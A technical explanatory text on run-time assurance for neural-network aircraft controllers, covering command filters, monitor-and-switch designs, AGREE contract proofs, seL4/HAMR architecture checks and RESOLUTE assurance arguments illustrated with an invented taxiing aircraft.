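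### Correcting commands with a filter

The run-time assurance module in the formation-flight study is a command filter. A switch replaces the complex function's commands altogether, whereas a filter changes each command only as much as safety requires. Hobbs and colleagues write the filter as an optimisation problem:

$$u_{act}(x) = \arg\min_{u} \|u_{des} - u\|^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad BC_i(x,u) \ge 0,\quad i = 1,\dots,M$$

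Here *x* is the state of the system, $u_{des}$ is the command from the network, and each barrier constraint $BC_i$ represents one safety requirement. The filter finds the command closest to $u_{des}$ that satisfies every constraint. If $u_{des}$ already satisfies them all, the filter leaves it unchanged.

To build a constraint, engineers choose a function $h_i(x)$ that measures the remaining safety margin and equals zero at the boundary. The constraint is then

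$$BC_i(x,u) = \dot{h}_i(x,u) + \alpha(h_i(x)) \ge 0,$$

where $\dot{h}_i$ is the rate at which the margin changes under command *u*, and α is an increasing function with α(0) = 0. A large margin may shrink quickly, a small one only slowly, and a margin of zero may not shrink at all.

Suppose a filter could set the taxiing aircraft's outward speed *u* directly and had to keep the aircraft's offset *y* within 8 metres. The margin *h* = 8 − *y* changes at the rate −*u*. With α(*h*) = 0.5*h*, the constraint becomes *u* ≤ 0.5(8 − *y*). At an offset of 4 metres the limit is 2 metres per second, so a command of 1 metre per second passes unchanged. At 7 metres the filter reduces the same command to 0.5 metres per second, and at 8 metres it allows no outward movement.

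A real aircraft cannot change its sideways speed instantly, so the margin must account for speed as well as position. Otherwise, as Hobbs and colleagues point out, a wingman at the minimum safe distance would count as safe even if it was closing too fast to avoid a collision. The margins must therefore describe something like the recoverable set, where some available command can always keep the system inside the set.

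Rowanhill, Hocking and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Gap*, wrote an assurance argument for this kind of filter, with military airworthiness approval in mind. The main things to show are that:

- every command from the network goes through the filter;
- engineers have derived each barrier function correctly from a safety requirement and from adequate models of the vehicle and its disturbances, such as wind;
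- some command always satisfies all the constraints together, and will still do so at the next step;
- the filter finds that command in time.

The evidence for the barrier functions includes their mathematical derivation, expert review, a table of limits on disturbances, and comparisons with a more detailed simulation.

Engineers could easily overlook conflicts between constraints, because each may be sound on its own. Suppose the taxiing aircraft is 7 metres out and a second constraint requires it to move outwards at at least 0.8 metres per second to avoid a parked truck. The first constraint allows at most 0.5, so no command satisfies both. The team must either prove that the aircraft can't reach such a state or put a switch and a backup behind the filter. In the formation-flight study, the filter has to alert the safety pilot if it can't find a safe command.

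A filter disrupts the journey less than a switch because it makes small corrections instead of halting the vehicle. But a filter adds two things to the trusted part of the system: an optimiser that runs at every step and a model of how the vehicle responds to each command. With a switch that triggers braking, the team only has to show how far the aircraft can drift before it stops, so a switch looks easier to defend for taxiing. The extra work on a filter is easier to justify in formation flight, where the aircraft cannot stop.

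### The collision-avoidance flight test

After the taxiing work, Collins and Boeing flight-tested run-time assurance with a network that plans a route around another aircraft, called the intruder. Osipychev, Margineantu and Chowdhary (2023) describe Boeing's planner in *Reinforcement Learning-Based Air Traffic Deconfliction*. They trained the network by trial and error in a simplified simulation, for about three years of simulated time. When the intruder is on a conflicting course, the planner takes less than 60 milliseconds to produce a route of 20 waypoints spaced 20 seconds apart.

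The planner avoided the intruder and returned to the original route in 98% of more than 10,000 random simulated encounters. Osipychev and colleagues consider the 2% failure rate too high for the planner to work without an assurance monitor. They also report a live demonstration in Washington State in 2021, using a Cessna Caravan.

In the flight-test architecture that Cofer presents, a second planner produces a backup to the network's route. The intruder's position comes from ADS-B, the signal aircraft use to broadcast their own positions. Software from Collins predicts the intruder's path and the test aircraft's path under each route, assesses whether the test aircraft would stay well clear, and selects a route.

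This monitor can reject a bad route before the aircraft starts flying it, which a position monitor cannot do. But the route monitor depends on a prediction of what the intruder will do. Boeing's planner assumes a single intruder that does not react or change its intentions. If the intruder turns, both routes may become unsafe, and the system must reassess them. A false ADS-B position would be worse because it could make both routes look safe when neither is.

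The demonstration included encounters from various directions, a moving weather cell, a deliberately defective network, and replanning to extend the period that the software could assess. Cofer's slides do not give the number of encounters, how close the aircraft came, or how often the software selected the backup route. The tests therefore show that the team could integrate the design and try it on realistic encounters, but they cannot be used to estimate a failure rate.

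In most of the simulated failures, according to Osipychev and colleagues, the aircraft started so close to the intruder that a conflict seemed inevitable. If so, the backup planner would have failed from the same positions, however well the switch worked. The system needs to raise the alert earlier, while the aircraft can still avoid the conflict.

Cofer also reports an analysis of the network with Marabou, a model checker for neural networks. Marabou can check a property for every input in a given range, whereas a simulation checks only the inputs somebody tries. As expected, the network always turned away when the two aircraft flew in the same direction less than 2,750 metres apart. But it did not turn away when an intruder was approaching at the minimum distance.

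This defect does not undermine the run-time assurance argument, which makes no assumption about the quality of the network's routes. The team can use it as a realistic test by starting a simulated encounter from that state and checking whether the software rejects the network's route and whether the backup route is any better. The backup route may be no better, because two aircraft flying head-on at 60 metres per second each get 120 metres closer every second, and if they are already at the minimum distance, getting any closer breaches it.

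## Evidence that the architecture is correct

A monitor that detects every dangerous drift and a backup that always stops the aircraft in time can still fail together. The alarm may go to a cockpit display instead of the switch. The network may have a second route to the steering, or it may share a processor with the monitor and use computing time the monitor needs. Every part may meet its own deadline while the deadlines add up to more than 0.5 seconds. Tests of individual parts can miss all of these faults.

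Cofer, Amundson and colleagues (2022), in *Cyber Assured Systems Engineering at Scale*, describe BriefCASE, a set of AADL tools for protecting aircraft from cyberattack. An engineer can use BriefCASE to insert a protective component into a design, such as a filter that blocks malformed messages. The tools then add four claims about the filter to the assurance case:

- The filter's code does what its contract requires.
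- The filter is connected at the right place in the model.
- No information flow in the model bypasses the filter.
- The filter's contract serves its purpose in the system.

The taxiing aircraft's monitor and switch need the same four claims. It makes sense to begin with the contract, because code that correctly implements the wrong contract does not provide protection.

### A contract that serves the system's purpose

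The table gives contracts for the invented taxiing aircraft. Time advances in steps of 0.1 seconds.

| Part | Assumes | Guarantees |
|---|---|---|
| Monitor | The sensors work. | The estimate is within 1.5 m of the true offset. The monitor trips at any estimate of 6.0 m or more, and then stays tripped. |
| Switch | The backup's command is valid. | Before a trip, the network's commands pass through, with a cap that keeps speed to 10 m/s and sideways drift to 1 m/s. After a trip, the backup's command replaces them. The brakes take hold within 0.5 s of the last reading that did not trip. |
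| Backup | The aircraft is moving at no more than 10 m/s. | The command is always valid. Once the brakes take hold, the aircraft stops within 2 m of further drift. |
| Network | Nothing | Nothing |
| Whole system | The sensors work, the surface and wind are permitted, and the first reading is below 6.0 m. | The aircraft stays within 10 m of the centreline. |

In AGREE, the monitor's second guarantee takes one line:

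`guarantee "trip" : tripped = (estimate >= 6.0 or prev(tripped, false));`

*AGREE Users Guide* (Gacek, Backes and colleagues, 2013) explains that `prev` gives the value from one step earlier. Here that value starts as false, and `tripped` stays true once it becomes true.

AGREE then has to prove two things. The assumption check shows that every component's assumptions follow from the system's assumptions and the guarantees of other components. The backup, for example, assumes a speed of at most 10 metres per second, which the cap in the switch ensures. Without the cap, nothing would limit the speed, because the network guarantees nothing. AGREE could then report a run in which the network accelerates the aircraft to 20 metres per second. At that speed, with the same angle and braking as before, the aircraft would drift 8 metres instead of 2 while stopping.

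The guarantee check shows that the components' guarantees together imply the system's guarantee. Backes, Cofer and colleagues (2015), in *Requirements Analysis of a Quad-Redundant Flight Control System*, write it as

$$\mathbf{H}(S_a) \wedge \bigwedge_{c} \mathbf{H}(c_g) \rightarrow S_g$$

Here $S_a$ and $S_g$ are the system's assumptions and guarantees, $c_g$ stands for the guarantees of component *c*, and **H** means "true at every step so far".

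The assumption check needs more care because components can depend on each other. In the taxiing aircraft, the switch relies on the backup for a valid command, and the backup relies on the switch for a safe speed. Reasoning of this kind can become circular. Suppose two components are connected in a loop, and each guarantees a positive output if its input is positive. Each guarantee would then justify the other component's assumption, but nothing would justify the pair. AGREE prevents this by putting the components in a fixed order. For each component *c*, it proves

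$$\Big(\mathbf{H}(S_a) \wedge \bigwedge_{w} \mathbf{Z}(\mathbf{H}(w_g)) \wedge \bigwedge_{v<c} \mathbf{H}(v_g)\Big) \rightarrow c_a$$

where **Z** means "true at the previous step" and counts as true at the start. A component may therefore rely on what earlier components in the order guarantee now, but only on what the others have guaranteed up to the previous step. If the backup comes before the switch, the switch can rely on the backup's current command. The backup can rely on the speed cap only up to the previous step. That is enough, because the aircraft's present speed results from earlier commands.

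AGREE also checks that no contract contradicts itself. If the switch's contract guaranteed both braking and not braking after a trip, any conclusion would follow, including that the aircraft stays within 10 metres.

### How the model checker finds a proof

AGREE translates both the contracts and the checks into Lustre, a language in which each variable is a sequence with one value per time step. It then runs a model checker such as JKind, which uses solvers for logic and arithmetic to search for a proof or a counterexample.

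The basic method is *k*-induction. The base case shows that the property holds for the first *k* steps of every run. The inductive case shows that if the property holds for *k* steps in a row, it also holds at the next step.

When *k* is 1, this is ordinary induction, and it fails for the taxiing aircraft. The model checker has to consider an aircraft 9.95 metres from the centreline whose monitor has only just tripped. The brakes are not on yet, so the aircraft could be at 10.05 metres one step later. But no run that starts correctly can reach that starting state, because the monitor would have tripped by 7.5 metres. Kahsai (2011), in *PKind*, notes that a counterexample to the inductive case may start from an unreachable state. Such a counterexample does not show that the design is faulty.

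A larger *k* solves the problem. When *k* is 5, the model checker examines half a second of history. If the brakes are still off at the end, the monitor had not tripped at the start, so the aircraft was then less than 7.5 metres out. It cannot be more than 8 metres out half a second later. For the braking phase, the proof also needs the lemma that the aircraft was at most 8 metres out when the brakes took hold. According to *Efficient Generation of Inductive Validity Cores for Safety Properties* (2016), JKind runs several proof methods in parallel, including one that generates lemmas from templates.

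A proof can also succeed because an assumption is too strong. *The JKind Model Checker* (2017) describes a feature that links a proven property to the parts of the model that the proof used. For the taxiing aircraft, those parts should include the backup's guarantee about stopping. If the guarantee is missing, the model implies that the aircraft stays near the centreline without needing its brakes, so one of the other assumptions is probably too strong.

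### What happens when the delay doubles

Suppose the supplier of the switch asks for a deadline of 1.0 seconds instead of 0.5, and the team changes that number in the contract. The monitor, switch and backup can all still meet their contracts, but the guarantee check now fails. AGREE might return a run like this one:

| Time | True offset | Estimate | Event |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 s | 7.4 m | 5.9 m | The monitor does not trip. |
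| 0.1 s | 7.5 m | 6.0 m | The monitor trips. |
| 1.0 s | 8.4 m | 6.9 m | The brakes take hold. |
| After braking | 10.4 m | 8.9 m | The aircraft stops beyond the limit. |

With a first estimate just below 6.0 metres, the final offset approaches

$$6 + 1.5 + 1 + 2 = 10.5 \text{ metres.}$$

The drift during the delay has increased from 0.5 metres to 1 metre, and the rest of the original threshold calculation is unchanged. The team could reject the longer deadline or lower the threshold to 5.5 metres, which brings the total back to 10 metres. A 5.5-metre threshold is still high enough to avoid unnecessary stops.

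Testing each component separately could not have found this fault, because every component met its contract. An engineer could find it by adding four numbers, but a real system has many more contracts, and someone would have to remember to repeat the sum after every change.

### Where AGREE's proofs stop

AGREE's result can depend on whether engineers model values as whole numbers or decimals. Gacek and colleagues show this with three components, A, B and C, in a system that accepts inputs below 10. A's output is less than twice the system's input, B's output is less than A's output plus 15, and C adds the two. The system is meant to guarantee that C's output is below 50. AGREE proves this for whole numbers but finds a counterexample for decimals, with an input of 9.5 and an output of 50. C's output is less than 15 plus four times the system's input, so with decimals the guarantee holds only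 for inputs up to 8.75.

JKind works with exact numbers and linear arithmetic. Exact numbers do not include the value "not a number", so a proof in AGREE could miss the programming error in which a failed sensor stops the monitor from ever tripping. The formula for sideways drift while stopping squares the speed, so it is not linear. The backup's contract therefore simply states 2 metres, and braking trials have to support that figure. AGREE also assumes that every component runs on the same clock. If the clocks on the aircraft's computers can differ, the engineers have to represent this in the contracts or show separately that it does no harm.

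Vague requirements may be a bigger obstacle than the mathematics. Backes and colleagues applied AGREE to a flight control system that NASA had designed with four redundant computers. On a laptop, JKind proved the contract for the whole system in 7 seconds and for a single computer in 115 seconds. But the requirement to "detect and mitigate" faults was too vague to formalise, and other requirements specified a certain quality of handling, which pilots judge subjectively. Backes and colleagues instead proved more precise properties, for example that the average signal to each actuator stays within bounds however many units fail. They consider these properties necessary for good handling, but the properties may not be sufficient, so an assurance case would need further evidence about handling.

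### The component is connected

AADL editors check that connected ports carry compatible data types, but a wrong connection can pass this check. Suppose the taxiing monitor has two true-or-false outputs, `tripped` and `healthy`, and somebody connects `healthy` to the switch's alarm input. The aircraft will then brake whenever the monitor is working, which the crew will notice at once, but they may not notice that the network gets control if the monitor fails. AGREE can catch the mistake because the switch no longer receives the signal that the monitor's guarantee describes.

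Connections can also add delay. Gacek and colleagues distinguish immediate connections, which deliver a value in the same time step, from delayed ones, which deliver it a step later. If the connections from the monitor to the switch and from the switch to the brakes are both delayed, and the 0.5 seconds doesn't include those delays, the aircraft can drift for another 0.2 seconds and could stop at 10.2 metres.

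Someone who rearranges the design for another reason can accidentally remove a correct connection. BriefCASE therefore checks that the protective component is still in place and unaltered.

### Nothing bypasses the switch

A bypass is a path through the model, so a program can find one by searching a graph with components as nodes and connections as arrows. The program removes the switch and finds everything the network can still reach. If that includes the steering or brakes, there is a bypass.

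Take a simplified taxiing model with five nodes: network, monitor, backup, switch and actuators (the steering and brakes). It has four arrows:

- network → switch
- monitor → switch
- backup → switch
- switch → actuators

With the switch removed, no arrow leads out of the network. The network can reach only itself, so the design passes.

Two engineers now make separate changes. One sends the network's map to the backup so that the backup can record it, which adds network → backup. The other adds a direct line from the backup to the brakes in case the switch fails, which adds backup → actuators. The search, again without the switch, now goes as follows:

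1. Start with the network.
2. Add the backup, because the network sends it a map.
3. Add the actuators, because the backup has a direct line to the brakes.

Only the two changes together create a bypass. The direct line alone gives the network no new route. The map connection alone gives it no route to the brakes, but lets it send data to a trusted component. Bad map data might crash the backup, so the team should investigate any trusted component that the search reaches, even if the search doesn't reach the actuators.

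BriefCASE includes a tool called Awas for searches like this. *Model-Driven Development for the seL4 Microkernel Using the HAMR Framework* (Belt, Robby and colleagues, 2022) applies it to a surveillance drone that receives messages from a ground station. An engineer can select one of the station's outputs and see every component its data could affect. The engineer can also write a rule that data from the station must pass through certain protective components before reaching the flight controller.

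Awas also uses the engineers' descriptions of how data flow inside each component. In the taxiing example, an engineer might declare that the map affects only the backup's log, not its braking command. The search would then find no path from the network to the brakes. But Belt and colleagues point out that BriefCASE does not enforce these descriptions in the source code. If a programmer later uses the map to decide how hard to brake, the bypass will exist even though the search finds none. The team must therefore inspect or analyse the backup's code, or remove the map connection.

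### Code that does what the contract requires

For some components, a tool can write the code and prove it correct. Belt and colleagues give an example of a contract suited to this, for a monitor that checks flight plans on the surveillance drone. The plans come from open-source software that might contain malicious code. The monitor checks that each waypoint is inside the permitted zones and outside the forbidden ones, and that no waypoint appears twice. If the plan passes, the monitor forwards it unchanged. If not, it raises an alert and forwards nothing, and the drone flies a preloaded route back to base.

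BriefCASE's SPLAT tool generates a program from such a contract, along with a proof that the program has the same meaning as the contract. The program is written in CakeML, a language whose compiler has been proved correct, so the combined proof extends to the binary instructions that the processor runs. The proof also covers running the program repeatedly on a schedule.

SPLAT's proof does not show that the contract is right. If someone types a trip threshold of 60 metres instead of 6.0, SPLAT will produce a monitor that trips at 60 metres. The guarantee check in AGREE should find that error, so the two proofs complement each other.

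Timing needs separate evidence because CakeML programs occasionally pause to reclaim unused memory (garbage collection). Cofer and colleagues had not found these pauses to be a problem in their applications, but they advise considering them where timing must be strictly predictable. The taxiing aircraft's delay budget leaves no time for them.

SPLAT can help with only part of the backup's contract. It could produce code that always issues a valid braking command, but no software proof can show that the tyres will grip.

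### From the model to the aircraft's computer

Even if every protective component is correct, the system still depends on other software to carry messages between components and start each one at the right time. On the surveillance drone, this software and the application code came to 42,235 lines, of which only 806 were application code (not counting three components in CakeML). A tool called HAMR generates the supporting code from the AADL model, along with the settings for seL4, a small operating-system kernel that keeps programs apart.

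HAMR produces descriptions of the information flows in the model and in the seL4 configuration, and a solver proves two properties about them:

- every flow in the model is in the configuration;
- the configuration has no flows that are missing from the model.

If the model has no bypass, the proof of the second property shows that HAMR has not added one. But these proofs cover only which components can communicate, not whether the generated code delivers every message on time or in the right order.

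The direction of each flow also matters. Suppose the taxiing aircraft's switch notifies the network that it has lost control, using a call that waits for a reply. A faulty network could then freeze the switch by not replying. Belt and colleagues found that earlier ways of connecting components on seL4 allowed this kind of blocking. HAMR instead uses memory that the sender can write to and the receiver can only read. The sender never waits, so a trusted component can safely send messages to an untrusted one.

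The seL4 kernel enforces the separation, and a machine-checked proof shows that its binary code satisfies its security properties. If the network's program crashes or an attacker takes control of it, the program cannot overwrite the monitor's memory or open a new channel to the brakes. This supports the assumption in AGREE that components interact only through the connections in the model.

A secure kernel does not make a system secure if engineers configure it badly. In 2007, a US government body published security requirements for kernels of this kind. It withdrew them in 2011, explaining that meeting them did not by itself give enough confidence in a larger system. HAMR's flow proofs address part of that problem, but they do not cover anything outside the model, such as a stray debugging cable.

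### Sharing a processor

seL4 can also divide a processor's time according to a fixed schedule. Suppose the taxiing aircraft's processor repeats a cycle of 100 milliseconds, with 10 for the monitor, 5 for the switch, 5 for the backup and 80 for the network. The network cannot use any of the monitor's 10 milliseconds, however busy it is.

But the designer has to choose the right schedule, because seL4 will enforce a bad one just as strictly. If the monitor sometimes needs 12 milliseconds, it will have to finish in the next cycle. The alarm then arrives 0.1 seconds late, which is enough to take the aircraft past its limit. The order matters too, because if the switch runs just before the monitor in each cycle, every alarm waits nearly a full cycle before the switch can act on it. BriefCASE can include the schedule in the contracts so that AGREE takes the order into account, but the running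 times have to come from tests or analysis.

Components also need a reliable signal to start. If the switch started only when a message arrived from the monitor, a failed monitor would stop the switch too. HAMR can add a component called a pacer, which starts the others once per cycle whether or not their neighbours are working. The switch can then detect that the monitor's messages have stopped and apply the brakes, if its contract requires this.

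These proofs do not cover every interaction. Belt and colleagues exclude effects inside the processor's hardware, which software alone cannot control. For example, the network might slow the monitor by filling a memory cache they share. The team should therefore measure the monitor's running time while the network is under maximum load.

The kernel's proof also depends on the type of processor. The surveillance drone used a board for which the seL4 proofs were complete. The BriefCASE team later put the system on a military helicopter's avionics, using boards with ARM Cortex-A53 processors. The kernel's code base was the same, but as of 2022 nobody had updated the proofs for those boards. Cofer and colleagues expected the updated proofs to differ only slightly. They may well have been right, but an assurance case for such a board should state that as an assumption instead of citing the existing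 proof as if it applied.

### INSPECTA: SysML v2 and Rust

Collins leads a follow-on project called INSPECTA, which DARPA funds to bring these methods into ordinary software development. *Industrial Scale Proof Engineering for Critical Trustworthy Applications (INSPECTA)* (Cofer, 2024) describes running AGREE automatically whenever an engineer submits a change to the model, and sending an email if a proof fails. In the taxiing example, this would catch the change from 0.5 to 1.0 seconds on the day somebody made it.

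INSPECTA also aims to close the gap in the kernel's hardware coverage. Proofcraft, a company that works on the seL4 proofs, is restructuring them so that a single main proof covers every processor that meets certain conditions. For a new board, a tool would extract the configuration and check those conditions.

The project is also moving from AADL towards SysML v2, a more general modelling language that its developers expect to have much wider commercial support. Engineers can mark parts of a SysML v2 model with AADL concepts such as threads and ports. *Protecting Safety-critical Software Intensive Systems From Malicious Action* (Hatcliff, Robby and Belt, 2025) presents a prototype editor that checks contracts between connected components while the engineer works on the model.

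For the code, INSPECTA uses Rust, which prevents many memory errors. *Model-based Development for seL4 Microkit/Rust with Integrated Formal Methods using HAMR* (Hatcliff, Robby and colleagues, 2025) demonstrates the process on an infant incubator with nine real-time tasks and about 40 component requirements. HAMR generates the outline of each component in Rust, including its contract. A developer fills in the code, and the Verus tool checks it against the contract. HAMR also turns the contract into a test that can run on thousands of random inputs. If Verus cannot complete a proof, the tests still provide some evidence, and a failing test gives the developer a concrete case to investigate.

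This approach suits more kinds of component than SPLAT does, because people write the code. But Verus checks the Rust source, so the assurance case needs a separate reason to trust the compiler. HAMR leaves another gap. Its team has written more than 150 pages of formal theory about how its models should behave when they run, but relies on manual inspection to connect that theory to the code generator.

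In September 2025, Hatcliff and colleagues still listed whole-system verification among their plans for the next six months. Checking components one at a time would not reveal the 10.5-metre problem, because the monitor, switch and backup all meet their contracts. But HAMR still accepts AADL models, so a team could write its components in Rust and use AGREE to check the system's guarantee.

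## Writing the argument in RESOLUTE so that a machine can check it

An argument in a document can become false without anyone noticing. For example, the document for the taxiing aircraft may still state that the network has no bypass to the steering after an engineer has added one to the AADL model. RESOLUTE guards against this by making the argument part of the model. Engineers write general rules about what supports a claim, and the tool applies those rules to the current design every time someone runs it. Gacek, Backes and colleagues introduced the language at Rockwell Collins, now part of Collins Aerospace, in *Resolute* (2014), and first used it to argue about the cybersecurity of drones.

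### Claims, rules and computations

A claim in RESOLUTE is a predicate, which is a statement with blanks that the tool fills in with parts of the model. "No other process can alter the memory of *p*" is a claim about any process *p*. A rule states what is enough to support it. Gacek and colleagues give two ways to support this one. The process may run on seL4, which protects memory by itself, or every process in the same physical memory may be known to write only where it should. Combined into one rule, they look like this:

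```
memory_protected(p : process) <=
  ** "No other process can alter the memory of " p **
  runs_on_seL4(p) or
  (forall (m : memory) (q : process).
     (bound(p, m) and bound(q, m)) => memory_safe(q))
```

The text between the double asterisks is for human readers, and the rest is for the tool. The symbol `=>` means "implies". If four processes share a memory chip, the second option produces four subclaims, one for each process. A few rules can therefore generate a long argument, and the argument changes when the model changes.

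`runs_on_seL4` and `bound` are computations, which read the model and return a value. For example, `bound` returns true if the model places a process in a given memory. A computation can also return a set or a number, such as the total message delay across a group of threads. Computations do not get their own lines in the assurance case, because a value by itself is not a claim. To show a result to reviewers, an engineer has to use it in a claim, such as "the message delay is within its limit".

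Computations can also call outside tools, for example to analyse a schedule or run a model checker. RESOLUTE reruns the tool each time it needs the result.

To apply the rules to a particular aircraft, the engineer adds a `prove` statement to a component in the model. The statement names a claim and the parts it should cover. RESOLUTE builds one assurance case for each `prove` statement.

### How the tool searches for a proof

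RESOLUTE treats all the rules as a set of assumptions, Γ, and the claim in the `prove` statement as a goal, *G*. It then looks for a proof of Γ ⊢ *G*, which means "*G* follows from Γ". The search works backwards from the goal:

- For a claim, it finds a rule for that claim and takes the body of the rule as its new goal.
- For "*A* and *B*" it has to prove both, and for "*A* or *B*" it has to prove one.
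- For a computation, it works out the value, and that branch of the proof ends if the value is true.
- For "forall", it goes through every item in turn:

$$\Gamma \vdash \forall x \in \{a_1,\dots,a_n\}.\ G(x) \quad \text{if} \quad \Gamma \vdash G(a_1),\ \dots,\ \Gamma \vdash G(a_n)$$

RESOLUTE can check every item in a model because the model has a finite number of threads, processes and connections. It cannot prove a claim about every speed between 0 and 10 metres per second this way. AGREE can handle such a range, and a RESOLUTE rule can call AGREE and use the result.

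When RESOLUTE finds a proof in its logic, it replaces each claim with its readable text and displays the result as an indented list, which is the assurance case.

A claim that uses "implies" can pass just because the model is incomplete. Suppose nobody has yet recorded which memory the steering process uses. Then `bound(p, m)` is false for every memory, the rule has no processes to check, and RESOLUTE reports that the steering's memory is protected. A better rule would also require that the process be bound to some memory in the model.

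### Why a claim cannot follow the word "not"

A rule gives one sufficient reason to believe a claim, and there may be others that nobody has written down. A claim may therefore be true even if the search for a proof fails, so RESOLUTE never lets an argument rely on the negation of a claim.

If a claim called `bypass` has a rule that checks for a direct connection from the network to the steering, RESOLUTE cannot prove `bypass` on a design where the network reaches the steering only through the backup. If the language allowed "not `bypass`" and treated any claim it could not prove as false, the argument would wrongly conclude that the aircraft has no bypass. Some logic-programming systems work this way.

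A computation may follow "not", because it has a single defining equation and its "false" is a definite answer. An argument that no bypass exists can therefore use the graph search from the previous section, which is a computation. It can instead state a positive claim, such as "the switch's output is the only wire into the steering unit", with rules for what counts as evidence of it. The search is quicker to repeat but covers only what is in the model, whereas the positive claim can rest on an inspection of the real aircraft, which might find wiring missing from the model.

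### A bypass on a quadcopter

Gacek and colleagues tested RESOLUTE on a small quadcopter from a DARPA project on secure vehicles. The quadcopter's motor controller was supposed to obey only the ground station. They argued that only the ground station can send messages that pass decryption, and that the motor controller receives only messages that have passed decryption.

The rules for the second part trace commands upstream from the motor controller to the navigation component, then to the telemetry component, and then to the decryption component. At each step, the rules also require that the connection cannot alter the message. Sensor readings are exempt because they do not come from the ground.

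The same rules and claims succeeded on one version of the model and failed on another, in which a safety controller could send radio commands to the navigation component without decryption. The bypass was apparently deliberate, because Gacek and colleagues describe the safety controller as "allowed" to skip decryption. RESOLUTE can show that the design doesn't satisfy the claim, but the team has to decide whether to remove the link or weaken the claim to "the ground station or the safety controller".

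This first model was simplified. The model of the real flight software had seven times as many software components, with 35 threads and more than 7,000 lines of AADL. Few of the rules needed to change, but the real design contained loops, which the upstream rules could not handle. If navigation sends its position to telemetry, and telemetry sends commands to navigation, then proving that navigation receives only decrypted messages requires proving the same for telemetry, which requires proving it for navigation, and so on without end. Stopping at the first repeat and calling the claim proved would be worse, since the proof for each component would then assume the claim for the other.

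Gacek and colleagues replaced these rules with a computation that builds the set of components that data can reach before decryption. They then show in the argument that the set is complete and that no component in it has access to the motor controller. Loops cause no problem, because reaching a component already in the set adds nothing new.

### Goals, strategies and solutions

The 2014 version of RESOLUTE had no way to express context or assumptions. By 2022, according to Cofer and colleagues, it could express arguments that comply with version 2 of the GSN standard. An author writes each claim as a goal or a strategy and can attach context, assumptions and a justification.

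The author can also mark a claim "undeveloped" or give it a "solution". RESOLUTE counts an undeveloped claim as unsupported and a claim with a solution as supported, because a solution is the author's explicit assertion that the evidence exists. For example, before the taxiing team has run its braking trials, the claim about stopping distance is undeveloped and the top claim fails. After the trials, somebody adds a solution that refers to the report, and the claim passes. It would pass even if the report described the wrong brakes, because RESOLUTE does not check the report's contents.

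These additions changed how authors can present an argument more than how the tool evaluates it. The documentation for Collins Aerospace's current tool, *Resolute*, still describes claims that depend on subclaims and on computations over an AADL model. The example below uses the 2014 notation, which is enough to show how the parts fit together.

### The taxiing argument as a set of rules

The rules below are for the invented taxiing aircraft. They are an illustration, and nobody has run them in the tool. The model has the same five components as before: the network (`NET`), monitor (`MON`), switch (`SW`), backup (`BAK`) and actuators (`ACT`), which are the steering and brakes. The top claim rests on one claim each for detection, intervention and architecture:

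```
safe_taxi(net : component, mon : component, sw : component,
          bak : component, act : component) <=
  ** "The aircraft stays within 10 m of the centreline" **
  detection(mon, sw, bak) and intervention(sw, bak)
    and architecture(net, mon, sw, act)

detection(mon : component, sw : component, bak : component) <=
  ** mon " trips early enough" **
  margins_fit(mon, sw, bak) and evidence(mon, "accuracy trials")

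intervention(sw : component, bak : component) <=
  ** sw " and " bak " stop the aircraft in time" **
  evidence(sw, "timing analysis") and evidence(bak, "braking trials")

architecture(net : component, mon : component,
             sw : component, act : component) <=
  ** net " acts only through " sw **
  alarm_connected(mon, sw) and no_bypass(net, sw, act)
```

Four more rules connect these claims to the model:

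```
margins_fit(mon : component, sw : component, bak : component) <=
  ** "Threshold, error and drift add up to at most 10 m" **
  property(mon, Taxi::Threshold) + property(mon, Taxi::Error)
    + property(sw, Taxi::Drift) + property(bak, Taxi::Drift) <= 10.0

evidence(x : component, item : string) <=
  ** "A reviewer accepted the " item " for " x **
  has_property(x, Taxi::Accepted)
    and member(item, property(x, Taxi::Accepted))

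alarm_connected(mon : component, sw : component) <=
  ** mon " has a connection to " sw **
  exists (c : connection).
    parent(source(c)) = mon and parent(destination(c)) = sw

no_bypass(net : component, sw : component, act : component) <=
  ** "No path from " net " to " act " avoids " sw **
  not member(act, reach({net}, sw))
```

`margins_fit` repeats the threshold calculation using values that engineers have stored in the model. With the original figures, the sum is exactly 10. `evidence` looks up a list of accepted reports attached to each component. It serves the same purpose as a solution in the newer language and relies just as much on a person's assertion.

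`no_bypass` puts "not" in front of a computation, which the language allows. The computation, `reach`, is the search from the previous section:

```
reach(found : {component}, sw : component) : {component} =
  let more : {component} = union(found,
    {parent(destination(c)) for (c : connection)
      | member(parent(source(c)), found)
        and not (parent(destination(c)) = sw)});
  if more = found then found else reach(more, sw)
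```

It stops when a round adds no new component. There are only three components besides the network and the switch, so it needs at most four rounds, even if the connections form a loop. The author has to make sure that it stops, because RESOLUTE does not require computations to finish, and the tool would search forever if one didn't.

Finally, the engineer adds one line to the model of the whole system:

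`prove (safe_taxi(NET, MON, SW, BAK, ACT))`

If the stored values are the original figures and a reviewer has accepted all three reports, the result is a tree in which every line passes:

```
✓ The aircraft stays within 10 m of the centreline
    ✓ MON trips early enough
        ✓ Threshold, error and drift add up to at most 10 m
        ✓ A reviewer accepted the accuracy trials for MON
    ✓ SW and BAK stop the aircraft in time
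        ✓ A reviewer accepted the timing analysis for SW
        ✓ A reviewer accepted the braking trials for BAK
    ✓ NET acts only through SW
        ✓ MON has a connection to SW
        ✓ No path from NET to ACT avoids SW
```

Now somebody adds a direct link from the network to the steering, perhaps to shorten the delay in normal driving:

`c5: port NET.steer_cmd -> ACT.steer_in;`

The first round of `reach` now adds `ACT` to the set, and three lines fail:

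```
! The aircraft stays within 10 m of the centreline
    ✓ MON trips early enough
        ✓ Threshold, error and drift add up to at most 10 m
        ✓ A reviewer accepted the accuracy trials for MON
    ✓ SW and BAK stop the aircraft in time
        ✓ A reviewer accepted the timing analysis for SW
        ✓ A reviewer accepted the braking trials for BAK
    ! NET acts only through SW
        ✓ MON has a connection to SW
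        ! No path from NET to ACT avoids SW
```

The other seven lines still pass, so the team can rule out the monitor and the brakes as the cause. In the RESOLUTE interface, an engineer can select a failed claim and go to the rule behind it or to the components named in the claim.

The same rules would catch the supplier's request for a 1.0-second deadline if somebody updates the drift stored for the switch, because `margins_fit` would then fail. If the engineer changes the deadline but forgets to update the drift, `margins_fit` will still pass. It would be safer for the rule to calculate the drift from the deadline in the switch's contract, so that the engineer has only one number to update.

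### What a passed check means

When every claim in the tree is ticked, the top claim follows from the rules and the model. The rules may still be unsound, the model may not match the aircraft, and the evidence may be poor. Gacek and colleagues note that RESOLUTE cannot check whether its users' rules are sound, so experts still have to review the argument. An author could even write a rule that supports "the aircraft is safe" with the single word `true`, and RESOLUTE would build a valid assurance case from it.

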